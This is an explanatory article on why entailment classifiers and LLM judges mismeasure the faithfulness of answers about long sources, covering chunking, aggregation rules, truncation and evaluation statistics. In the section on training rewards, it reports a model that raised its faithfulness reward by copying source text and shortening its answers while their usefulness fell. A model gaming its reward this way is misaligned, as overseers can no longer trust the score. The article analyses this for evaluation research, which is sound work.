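# Why entailment classifiers and LLM judges mismeasure the faithfulness of long-context answers

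## What faithfulness to a source means and how a score is checked

People increasingly ask language models about a text they supply, such as a contract, a patient's file, a novel, or a folder of research papers. The answer is useful only if it is based on that text. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the *source*, the document or documents the answer should be based on, supports everything in the answer, whether or not the source is true. Some researchers call this *groundedness*, and most call a lapse in it a *hallucination*. Few people have time to check answers against a 300-page source by hand, so developers use other models to check them, and the verdicts or scores these models return are sometimes wrong too.

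### Faithful, true and useful

Suppose the source is a 1990 encyclopaedia article that lists nine planets, and the question is how many planets the Solar System has. The answer "nine" is faithful to the article, although it has been false since astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. The correct answer, "eight", is unfaithful because it contradicts the article.

The reader often needs the faithful answer, even when it looks like the worse one. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a practitioner's guide, gives the examples of medical instructions for a particular patient, which may depart from the usual guideline, and contracts that define a term in their own way. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, likewise distinguish factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to the world, and their benchmark tests only the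 first. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, created conflicts between the two to use as training data. They replaced the right answer in a fact with a similar but wrong one, had GPT-4o write a passage around the altered fact, and rewarded a model for answering from the passage rather than from memory.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects what drove its answer.

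Checking often starts by splitting an answer into *claims*, single checkable statements. The guide's example is a sentence with three claims: a tenant broke a lease by missing three payments, failing to keep up the insurance and subletting without permission. A claim can fail in two ways. A *contradicted* claim conflicts with the source, as "eight planets" conflicts with the 1990 article. An *unsupported* claim is one the source neither confirms nor contradicts. If the answer added "and a probe flew past Pluto in 2015", that would be true but unsupported, because no article from 1990 could back it. One passage is usually enough to show a contradiction, but a checker has to cover the whole source to show that support is missing, which gets harder as the source gets longer.

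The obvious faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. Jacovi and colleagues chose a stricter rule, under which a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95 by the share and 0 by the stricter rule. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a 20-claim answer would be fully faithful only about 67% of the time. So the two rules can give the same model very different scores even when every claim is judged correctly.

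Neither rule measures whether an answer is useful. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and a model replies that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue. The annual report fully supports this reply, so it is faithful, but it is incomplete and doesn't answer the question. Jacovi and colleagues therefore check separately whether a response addresses the request, and they count one that fails as inaccurate even if it is fully grounded. Judges also need to be tested on each quality separately. Using a test set that scores faithfulness, completeness, conciseness and refusal separately, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that many models were strongly biased towards shorter responses. They did well on conciseness and much worse on completeness, a difference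 that a single combined score would have hidden.

### What a long source adds

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. About 100 tokens make 75 English words. At that rate, 500 tokens fill most of a single-spaced page, 16,000 tokens make a 12,000-word report of roughly 25 pages, and 100,000 tokens make a 75,000-word novel. The *context length* is the number of tokens the model is processing at once, and the *context window* is the maximum it can accept. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a window of a million tokens, enough for ten such novels.

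Papers in this literature use "long" for documents of very different lengths. The documents in the benchmark of Jacovi and colleagues average 2,500 tokens, about four pages, and run to 32,000 at most. The novels in NovelQA, a reading-comprehension test described in the practitioner's guide, often exceed 200,000 tokens. A scorer that does well on the four-page documents may not do well on novels, and the only way to find out is to test it on novels.

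A checker has to work from the same source as the model that wrote the answer, and the source's length is only part of the difficulty. For example, suppose the source is ten years of a company's annual reports and the claim is that its debt rose every year after the merger. The date of the merger is in one report and the debt figures are in several others, hundreds of pages apart. Every report has a sentence about debt in nearly the same words, so a search for a matching sentence can easily return the wrong year. No sentence states the trend, so both the model and the checker have to work it out from the separate figures. Reflection AI built training tasks with all of these features, putting between 2 and 40 documents on one topic into a single context and asking for comparisons across them, or for answers that take four to seven chained steps of retrieval or calculation.

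### The two instruments

An *entailment classifier*, or NLI (natural language inference) model, takes a *premise*, which is assumed to be true, and a *hypothesis*, the statement to test against it. For faithfulness, the premise is source text and the hypothesis is a claim. The classifier returns a probability for each of three labels: entailment (the premise supports the hypothesis), contradiction (the premise conflicts with it), and neutral (the premise does neither). With the 1990 article as the premise and "The Solar System has eight planets" as the hypothesis, a good classifier might return 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. Some trained checkers return a single number instead. The model behind the hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering from documents, returns a value between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. When a source is too long to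 serve as one premise, developers split it into *chunks*, which the classifier scores separately, and combine the scores with an *aggregation rule*, such as the maximum or the mean.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output. A single prompt contains the instructions, the source, the answer, and usually the user's request. The judge replies in text with a yes or no, a verdict on each claim, or a grade from 1 to 5, depending on the instructions. The judges of Jacovi and colleagues return one label for a whole response, while Reflection AI's judge works claim by claim.

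Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that LLM evaluators commonly track human judgement most closely, but this doesn't show whether LLM judges are better than entailment classifiers. They count nearly any evaluator with a transformer architecture, the design behind almost all current language models, as an LLM, and that includes modern entailment classifiers.

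### Testing the scorer

*Meta-evaluation* means comparing a scorer's verdicts with labels that researchers trust, usually human ones. Suppose annotators label 100 answers, 90 of them faithful and 10 unfaithful, and a scorer gives these verdicts:

| Annotators' label | Scorer passes | Scorer flags |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (90) | 81 | 9 |
| Unfaithful (10) | 4 | 6 |

The scorer agrees with the annotators on 87 of the 100 answers, but passing every answer unread would have agreed on 90. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of faithful answers that the scorer passes (81 of 90, or 0.90) and the share of unfaithful answers that it rejects (6 of 10, or 0.60). Here it is 0.75. Passing everything scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

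The difference is not academic. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates for their judges on 402 responses with human labels, most of them faithful. With one template GPT-4o agreed with the labels 83.7% of the time while letting through 98.4% of the unfaithful responses, which works out at a balanced accuracy of about 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a template that goes through the response span by span, agreed only 77.8% of the time and comes out at about 0.78. Plain accuracy puts the worthless judge on top. (Both models date from 2024, but the arithmetic has not aged.)

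Balanced accuracy needs a cut-off between pass and fail, but *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn faithful item scores higher than a randomly drawn unfaithful one, with ties counting half. If three faithful claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unfaithful claims score 0.6 and 0.3, the faithful claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A scorer with a perfect AUC can still fail in use. If two faithful claims score 0.99 and 0.98 and two unfaithful claims score 0.97 and 0.96, the AUC is 1, but a cut-off at 0.5 passes all four, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5.

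The *Matthews coefficient* uses all four cells of the table at once. Write TP for faithful answers that pass, TN for unfaithful answers that the scorer flags, FP for unfaithful answers that pass and FN for faithful answers that it flags. The coefficient is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient runs from −1 (every verdict wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1. For the table, it is (81 × 6 − 4 × 9) / √(85 × 90 × 10 × 15), or about 0.42. That looks much worse than 0.75, partly because the scale is different and partly because the coefficient also reflects how often a flag is correct. Of the 15 answers the scorer flagged, only 6 were flagged correctly.

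*Rank correlation* measures how closely a scorer's ordering matches people's. Suppose annotators rank four models A, B, C, D and a scorer ranks them A, C, B, D. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. B and C are each out by one place, so the result is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Even when the correlation is fairly high, the two rankings can disagree widely about a single model. Young compared two ways of scoring twelve models (for faithfulness in the other sense, but the statistic is the same) and found a correlation of 0.67, though one model was first on one list and seventh on the other. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low, so a scorer that gave every model 20 points more than people did would still correlate perfectly.

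All of these statistics depend on trusted labels, which are slow to produce for long sources. At 250 words a minute, an annotator needs five hours to read a 100,000-token source once, before judging a single claim. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found a severe shortage of long-context benchmarks for testing hallucination detectors and attributed it partly to this burden on annotators. The scorers have therefore been tested least on long sources, where people most want to use them.

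### What depends on the scores

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ranks fifteen models by faithfulness, with grounding scores from 29.3% for o4 mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Just below the top, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score within a point of one another, and the first two are also the judges. The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores because models tend to favour their own output, but with gaps this small, a slight remaining bias could change the order.

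Vectara's leaderboard uses the company's trained classifier to rank models on their summaries of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The measured hallucination rate tends to rise with article length. Because the same classifier scores every length, this trend could mean that the summaries get worse on longer articles, that the classifier does, or both. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges that both trained detectors and LLM judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

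Developers also use scores to decide whether to release a system. Microsoft advises developers on its Azure AI Foundry platform to set pass/fail thresholds on measures that include groundedness before an AI agent reaches users. Passing depends on the level of the score, not on how the models rank, so a lenient scorer would still pass bad systems even if it had an excellent rank correlation.

The newest use of these scores is as a training reward, which shifts a model's weights towards answers the scorer rates highly. Reflection AI trained Beam partly on a judge's verdicts about whether the context supported each claim. It also reports that judges become less reliable as the input grows, and it added a second set of long-context tasks that needs no judge. Entailment classifiers are used as rewards too. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical questions, bases part of its reward on an NLI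 model's entailment probability.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to raise the share of its sentences that a checker found supported in a handful of retrieved passages. On one question set, the score rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the proportion of text copied verbatim from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the rate of matches with reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A copied sentence is almost certain to count as supported, so the quickest way to raise the score was to copy instead of writing new sentences. This could happen even if the checker made no mistakes, because the reward depended only on faithfulness, and most of the short answers probably were faithful.

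## How entailment classifiers score a long source, and where length breaks them

Most entailment classifiers were trained on premises of a sentence or two, so they have to score a report or a novel in chunks. Three widely used tools that do this, SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, date from 2021 to 2024. They are older than today's language models, but they take little compute to run, and researchers still apply them to long documents.

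### Split, score, combine

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, split both the source and the summary into sentences. An off-the-shelf classifier then gives every pair a probability of entailment. Their example has four source sentences and a three-sentence summary, and nothing in the source supports the last summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
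|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Column maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no training of its own, keeps the maximum of each column, because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the source. It then averages the maxima, which gives 0.67 here and would give 0.985 without the unsupported sentence. In a longer answer, a single error would lower the average less, just as it would lower the share of supported claims less.

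A single outlier can determine the maximum, so Laban and colleagues also built a learned version that uses the whole column. It groups each column's scores into a histogram. With five equal bins, the first column becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 (two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, one above 0.8). The actual version has 50 bins and learns a weight for each from 10,000 synthetic examples. The weighted counts give a score for each summary sentence, and the summary's score is again the mean of those scores. On six sets of news summaries, the learned version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the zero-shot version.

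That lead depended on choosing a separate cut-off for each dataset. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports results for both versions on a different benchmark of ten datasets. With the cut-off fixed at the middle of the score range, the learned version averaged 62.1% and the zero-shot version 67.9%. With tuned cut-offs, the learned version averaged 71.3% and the zero-shot version 70.4%. Someone checking answers about a new kind of document usually has no labels to tune on.

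AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the maximum and the mean but uses much larger pieces of source. It was trained on 4.7 million text pairs from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarization (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). AlignScore cuts the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words and scores each answer sentence against each chunk. The underlying model, RoBERTa, reads at most 512 tokens, and a 350-word chunk takes up about 470 of them, which leaves just enough room for the answer sentence.

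MiniCheck returns a yes or no for each answer sentence. It has no contradiction label, because contradictions were rare in its developers' test data, and it counts a sentence as supported if at least one document supports it. For training, GPT-4 wrote short documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two separate sentences, then wrote versions with one of the two missing. The developers added claims about pieces of news articles and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset. The largest of the original models nearly matched GPT-4 on the ten datasets (74.7% against 75.3%) and cost $0.24 to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current LLM judges, but the price difference explains why people keep using small classifiers.

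| Tool | Source text scored at one time | Training data | Rule over source pieces | Rule over answer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | One sentence | Entailment pairs, mostly single sentences | Maximum | Mean |
| SummaC, learned | One sentence | The same, plus 10,000 synthetic summaries | Learned weights on a histogram | Mean |
| AlignScore | About 350 words | 4.7 million pairs from seven tasks | Maximum | Mean |
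| MiniCheck | 400 tokens to 500 words, depending on the model | 14,000 synthetic pairs averaging 164 to 189 words, plus 21,000 entailment pairs | Maximum | None (a verdict per sentence) |

### Why training on short premises matters

A competitive classifier, given the whole source from the example above as one premise and the whole summary as one hypothesis, put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the summary's third sentence has no support. In pilot tests, Laban and colleagues found that such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. A classifier trained only on sentence-length premises has had no training in finding one relevant sentence among fifty. It may also have learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. That works tolerably for short premises, but a long document contains most of the words in almost any claim about it, true or false.

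How much the splitting helps depends on the training data. With a model trained only on MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset, the zero-shot method scored 56.4% on whole documents and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model trained on MultiNLI plus VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, it scored 72.1% both ways. The two models also differ in architecture, so the data may not explain the whole difference. The documents were news articles, averaging 33 sentences in one of the six datasets, so the second model's stable performance hasn't really been tested on long documents.

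MiniCheck's results have a similar limit. The longest documents in its benchmark average under 1,900 words, or about four chunks. On the two datasets with the longest documents, MiniCheck trailed GPT-4 by 8 points on one and led by 7 on the other, so length alone doesn't decide which is better up to about 1,900 words. The benchmark contains nothing close to the length of a 75,000-word novel, which makes more than 200 chunks of AlignScore's size.

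### Truncation

If nobody splits the source, a model with an input limit drops whatever doesn't fit. A 512-token model reads the first 3% of a 16,000-token report and about half a percent of a 100,000-token novel. Claims that rest on the remainder look unsupported, even if they are accurate. The model can also accept a false claim, for example that a company will pay a dividend, when page 2 of its report announces the dividend and page 40 cancels it.

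Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, found that scorers of this period cut, on average, more than half the tokens of a long source. They tested how well BARTScore, the probability a summarization model assigns to a summary given its source, agreed with human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On scientific papers averaging 6,515 tokens, tau was 0.49 when BARTScore used the truncated paper and 0.61 when it used short passages retrieved from the whole paper. On biomedical papers averaging 3,209 tokens, the figures were 0.39 and 0.61.

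The human ratings probably make that gain look larger than it is. Bishop and colleagues showed their annotators two passages for each summary sentence, chosen by the same kind of similarity search that the new method uses, so the annotators missed any evidence that the search missed. Bishop and colleagues also tested the method on an older set of 40 biomedical summaries whose annotators had considered the entire article. There the new method reached only 0.29, against 0.22 for truncated BARTScore and 0.26 for ROUGE-2, which just counts shared word pairs.

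### What a chunk boundary cuts off

Splitting the source into chunks lets the classifier score all of it, but separates sentences that depend on each other. Suppose one chunk ends with "Ms Okafor joined the board in 2011" and the next begins "She resigned two years later". The claim that Okafor resigned in 2013 is true, but neither chunk supports it alone, so the scorer flags it as unsupported. Splitting can also make a false claim look supported by cutting off a qualification. If one chunk ends with "The supplier may end the contract on 30 days' notice" and the next begins "This right starts in the third year", the first chunk seems to support the false claim that the supplier can end the contract on 30 days' notice at any time.

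At 20 words a sentence, a 350-word chunk holds about 17 sentences, so roughly one sentence in 17 is separated from the sentence before it. With SummaC's original sentence-level setting, every sentence is. *MiniCheck* switched SummaC to paragraphs for its comparison and found that this made it both more accurate and faster. Overlapping chunks would fix the Okafor case, but not a contract that defines "supplier" on page 3 and uses the word on page 90.

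Pronouns in the answer also cause trouble, because the scorer checks each answer sentence on its own. *MiniCheck* tested whether it helped to have GPT-4 rewrite each claim so that it could stand alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but no scorer improved and some lost up to 1.4 points. The paper suggests that models guess the missing context well when the claim has already been matched to the right document. That explanation is less reassuring when the document is a novel in which "he" could refer to any of dozens of characters. Rewriting the claim also leaves pronouns in the source unresolved.

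### Retrieval that misses the evidence

Scoring every sentence of a long source is slow, so LongDocFACTScore scores only the likeliest passages. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method finds the K source sentences whose embeddings lie closest to that of the answer sentence. It adds the neighbouring sentence on each side to make a snippet. Write s₁ to s_J for the answer sentences, d_jk for the k-th snippet retrieved for sentence s_j, and m for whatever scorer the user plugs in. The score of the answer is

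(1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ m(sⱼ, dⱼₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

For example, an answer has two sentences and K = 3. The snippet scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first sentence and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for the second. Averaging the highest score for each sentence gives (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65.

Bishop and colleagues set K to 3, so the scorer processes only a small part of each paper. On fifteen papers this took 8 seconds, compared with 134 seconds for scoring every sentence. However, the scorer cannot use evidence that the search leaves out. Embedding similarity finds sentences on the same topic in similar words, so in the earlier example of a company's debt over ten annual reports, the three best matches may all come from the wrong years. If the relevant sentence uses "borrowings" or "it", the search may rank it even lower.

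More retrieval did not help in their test. Agreement with the human ratings was 0.605 at K = 1, 0.610 at K = 3 and 0.575 when the method scored every sentence. This comparison too favours a small K, since the annotators had seen only two retrieved snippets. But agreement would also be expected to fall as the method takes a maximum over more candidates.

### The maximum rule

Suppose a claim is false, and any one chunk has a probability p of wrongly appearing to support it. Under the maximum rule the claim passes if even one chunk goes wrong. If the chunks err independently, all n of them correctly reject the claim with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the claim passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and 350-word chunks:

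| Chunks | Length of source | False claims that pass | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,750 words | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| 34 | 12,000 words | 29% | 0.86 |
| 200 | 70,000 words | 87% | 0.57 |

The last column assumes that every true claim passes. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on single chunks is little better than chance on a novel. Keeping false passes to 5% over 200 chunks would require an error rate of 0.026% per chunk, or about one in 3,900. Raising the cut-off would lower this rate somewhat, but there is often little room to do so because classifier probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

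The 87% figure assumes that errors on different chunks are independent, which isn't true of real sources. Depending on how the errors are related, the chance of a false pass over 200 chunks can be anywhere from 1% (all chunks err together) to 100%. If the source repeats itself, so that the 200 chunks behave like 20 groups of ten identical ones, the chance is 18%. If instead one false claim in ten is deceptive enough to have a 10% chance of passing against each chunk, and the other nine never pass, the average error per chunk is still 1%, but only about 10% of false claims pass, however long the source is.

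The risk of error can also vary from chunk to chunk. If 180 of the 200 chunks are about something else and carry no risk, and the other 20 carry a 10% risk each, a false claim passes 88% of the time. So the number of passages that resemble the claim matters more than the number of pages. A false claim is more likely to pass when the source is ten annual reports with the same headings than when it is a novel of the same length that keeps changing its subject.

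AlignScore makes this kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues gave it a passage about Napoleon's marriage to the Archduchess Marie Louise, and it scored a claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.965. It also gave 0.02 to a correct claim that wrote an elevation as "2000 ft" where the source had "2,000 ft". A scorer that misses a wrong name will probably miss it in every chunk where the real person appears, so such errors are far from independent. The 1% in the table is also too low for claims that are almost right.

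Direct evidence on the effect of length is limited. Wang and colleagues tested AlignScore on research papers of up to 4,000 and up to 16,000 tokens, with two kinds of machine-made false statement. At the greater length, its AUC (out of 100) fell from 62.4 to 59.4 on one kind and rose from 71.8 to 75.2 on the other. The AUC of their retrained version fell on both, from 71.4 to 60.7 and from 82.5 to 79.6. Sixteen thousand tokens make about 34 chunks, for which the formula with p = 1% predicts a 29% false-pass rate. AUC need not fall as fast as that rate rises, because extra chunks can also raise the scores of true claims. The maximum rule therefore does some harm in three of the four comparisons, but these results don't show the collapse that the formula would predict for a novel if errors were independent across chunks.

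Replacing the maximum with a mean over the source doesn't solve the problem. If one chunk in 200 gives a true claim a score of 0.98 and the others give it 0, the mean is about 0.005. Even on short news articles, Laban and colleagues found that averaging over source sentences cut balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 62.8%. The section on LLM judges covers experiments that compare more aggregation rules on longer sources.

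### Using the contradiction score

The scoring described so far uses only the entailment probability. A claim that the source contradicts and a claim that it never mentions can both have an entailment probability of 0.02, and only the contradiction and neutral probabilities distinguish them. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. In this example, the contradicted claim scores −0.93 if its contradiction probability is 0.95, while the unmentioned claim scores −0.01 if its contradiction probability is 0.03.

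The change raised AUC by an average of 1.9 points across nine datasets. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, which rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On the five summary datasets, the effect ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points. About 2,700 faithful items had an entailment probability near zero, and the classifier labelled almost all of them neutral. Nearly everything it labelled contradictory was unfaithful, so a high contradiction score is better evidence of an error than a low entailment score. Laban and colleagues gained less from adding the contradiction score in SummaC. It lowered their best model's score from 74.4% to 74.0% and improved two weaker models by a point or less.

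A long source makes the contradiction score harder to use. Taking only the highest entailment score across chunks misses a later amendment that overturns a clause the claim relies on. Taking the highest contradiction score makes false alarms more likely as the number of chunks grows. "Debt fell in 2014" can look like a contradiction of "Debt rose in 2015", and if 1% of chunks independently raise a false alarm, 87% of true claims will get at least one from a source of 200 chunks. Steen and colleagues gave the classifier the source in one piece, so their results don't show how often this happens.

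### A stress test on long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which covered six scorers: BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, a later seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and UniEval, which turns evaluation into yes-or-no questions for a language model. The sources came from three datasets: science fiction stories averaging 6,131 tokens (SQuALITY), European Court of Human Rights judgments averaging 10,840 (LexAbSumm), and sets of computer science papers averaging 14,652 (ScholarQABench). The scoring followed the LongDocFACTScore method.

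The summaries had no human labels of faithfulness, so a low score is evidence of a scorer's mistake only if the summaries were good. Mujahid and colleagues list all three sets as human-written and say that experts wrote the SQuALITY summaries. Human authorship is doubtful for ScholarQABench, because the one summary they print from it looks like pasted chatbot output. It starts as ordinary prose, then turns into numbered headings with bold "Problem" and "Impact" labels, and skips from number 3 to number 5. Low scores on ScholarQABench may therefore be partly deserved, while low scores on the other two sets are more probably the scorer's mistakes.

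The researchers first varied how many neighbouring sentences went into each retrieved snippet. The first number in each table cell is the mean score with no neighbours, and the second is the mean score with two on each side.

| Scorer | SQuALITY | LexAbSumm | ScholarQABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| MiniCheck | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
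| SummaC, learned | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| AlignScore | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| UniEval | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

With no neighbouring sentences as context, AlignScore gives the expert-written SQuALITY summaries 0.10 and UniEval gives them 0.67. A pass mark of 0.5 would therefore fail the set on AlignScore and pass it on UniEval. The gap doesn't show that the two would rank summaries differently, because their scales differ. AlignScore gains most from extra context, as one might expect, since it was built for 350-word chunks and is given single sentences here. The score from the learned version of SummaC hardly changes, perhaps because its weights come from histograms of whole articles and each histogram here has only one to five entries.

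MiniCheck's results show how much retrieval can lower scores. The version in this study accepts 32,000 tokens, and in the rewriting tests it appears to have received whole documents instead of snippets. Its mean score for the original SQuALITY summaries was 0.56 in those tests, up from between 0.11 and 0.19 with snippets. On LexAbSumm it was 0.84, up from between 0.47 and 0.60. Because people wrote these summaries, the snippets probably often left out the evidence for them, though without labels, some of the rise could come from MiniCheck being more lenient with whole documents.

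Some scores would stay low even with perfect retrieval. Mujahid and colleagues print a SQuALITY summary which states that the story implies a planet is Earth's second moon, and that the story's author does not describe a stretch of marshland. No passage states either point, and the second concerns what the whole story leaves out.

For the main test, GPT-4o rewrote every summary in seven ways that were supposed to leave it faithful: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, narrowing its vocabulary, making it more concise, restating it with logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. A sound scorer should hardly react. These are the mean scores for the legal summaries, where the changes were largest:

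| Scorer | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| SummaC, learned | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

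Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore from just above 0.5 to well below it, while MiniCheck and UniEval stayed close to their original scores. Just replacing words with synonyms cut BARTScore from 0.16 to 0.07. Adding a sentence from the source raised five of the six scores, although it made the summaries worse. A model trained on a faithfulness score can exploit this same bias toward copied text.

The negated summaries that Mujahid and colleagues used to test MiniCheck and UniEval may often contradict the originals, so the results don't establish their conclusion that these metrics handle logically equivalent negations badly. No person checked the rewrites, and an entailment classifier the researchers ran labeled between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other type of rewrite. The researchers reply that negation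 spread over a whole summary can look contradictory sentence by sentence. But the example they print is plainly wrong, because the original says that data-driven solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite says that they do not.

If many of the negated summaries are false, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval are correct, and the concern is the scorers whose scores barely changed. AlignScore gave the original SQuALITY summaries 0.18 and the negated ones 0.20, and the learned version of SummaC gave them 0.23 and 0.22.

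Finally, Mujahid and colleagues measured how closely each summary sentence resembled the whole source by averaging its embedding similarity to every source sentence. On the legal judgments, scores fell steadily as this average rose. They also fell on the stories, but less. AlignScore and BARTScore dropped most sharply, while MiniCheck and UniEval dropped less. The researchers explain that a sentence resembling the whole source is usually a general one, which condenses many passages and isn't supported by any single one. On ScholarQABench the trend reversed for many scorers, perhaps because several papers state the same general point outright, and any one of them is enough to support it.

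## Claims that no single passage supports

A scorer that checks one passage at a time can fail even when the source is very short. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) uses the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", which needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The passages prove the claim together, but none supports it alone. A flawless classifier would therefore label each passage "neutral", and the maximum rule would reject a true claim.

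When the passages that together support a claim fall into separate chunks, the classifier can judge every chunk correctly and the final verdict will still be wrong. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, though it would help with the occasional mistakes that add up over the many chunks of a long source. Length does make the problem more common, because the passages are more likely to be split up in a longer source.

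Claims that combine facts are common. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn documents into graphs of people and things joined by relations, then counted the connected relations behind each supported, model-written sentence. Depending on the task, 49% to 57% of these sentences involved at least two relations. Some of those relations appear in the same paragraph, so the share of claims that need separate passages is lower.

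### Five kinds of synthesis claim

The simplest kind is a *conjunction* spread over passages, such as "The lease bans pets and the tenant kept a dog", where the ban is on page 4 and the dog is in an inspection report on page 60. Each chunk supports half of the claim, so the right answer for each is neutral. Refuting a conjunction is easier than supporting it. The judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) require the cited passages to establish the whole claim before it counts as supported, but let one passage that contradicts any part refute it. A passage-by-passage scorer can therefore find the refutation but not the support. Chains like the Acme claim add a retrieval problem, since the sentence about Alder shares only the word "France" with the claim. (Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check search agents' reasoning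 one link at a time.)

*Totals and comparisons* need a calculation as well. Lei and colleagues give the example of two separate statements, that a shop is open on Monday and that it is open on Tuesday, and a claim that it opens two days a week. Neither statement contains the number two, and the claim holds only if no third opening day appears elsewhere in the source. Such questions are now standard in tests of long-document reading; *XL-DocBench* (2026), for example, includes comparison, ranking and aggregation among its reasoning types.

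A claim of *absence*, such as "The report never mentions a lawsuit", is about every passage. One passage that doesn't mention a lawsuit doesn't show what the others contain, so the right label is again neutral and the maximum rule rejects the claim. If the classifier treats the lack of a mention as support, the result is worse, because one such passage is enough to pass the claim even when page 90 describes a lawsuit. The minimum rule fits better, since the claim is true only if no passage mentions a lawsuit, but a single false alarm then fails a true claim.

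Claims about order and cause depend on how events are connected. For example, if one passage records an auditor's resignation and another records that the board had hidden a loan, neither supports the whole sentence "The auditor resigned because the board had hidden a loan". Splitting the sentence into two claims lets both pass, but leaves the causal link between them unchecked.

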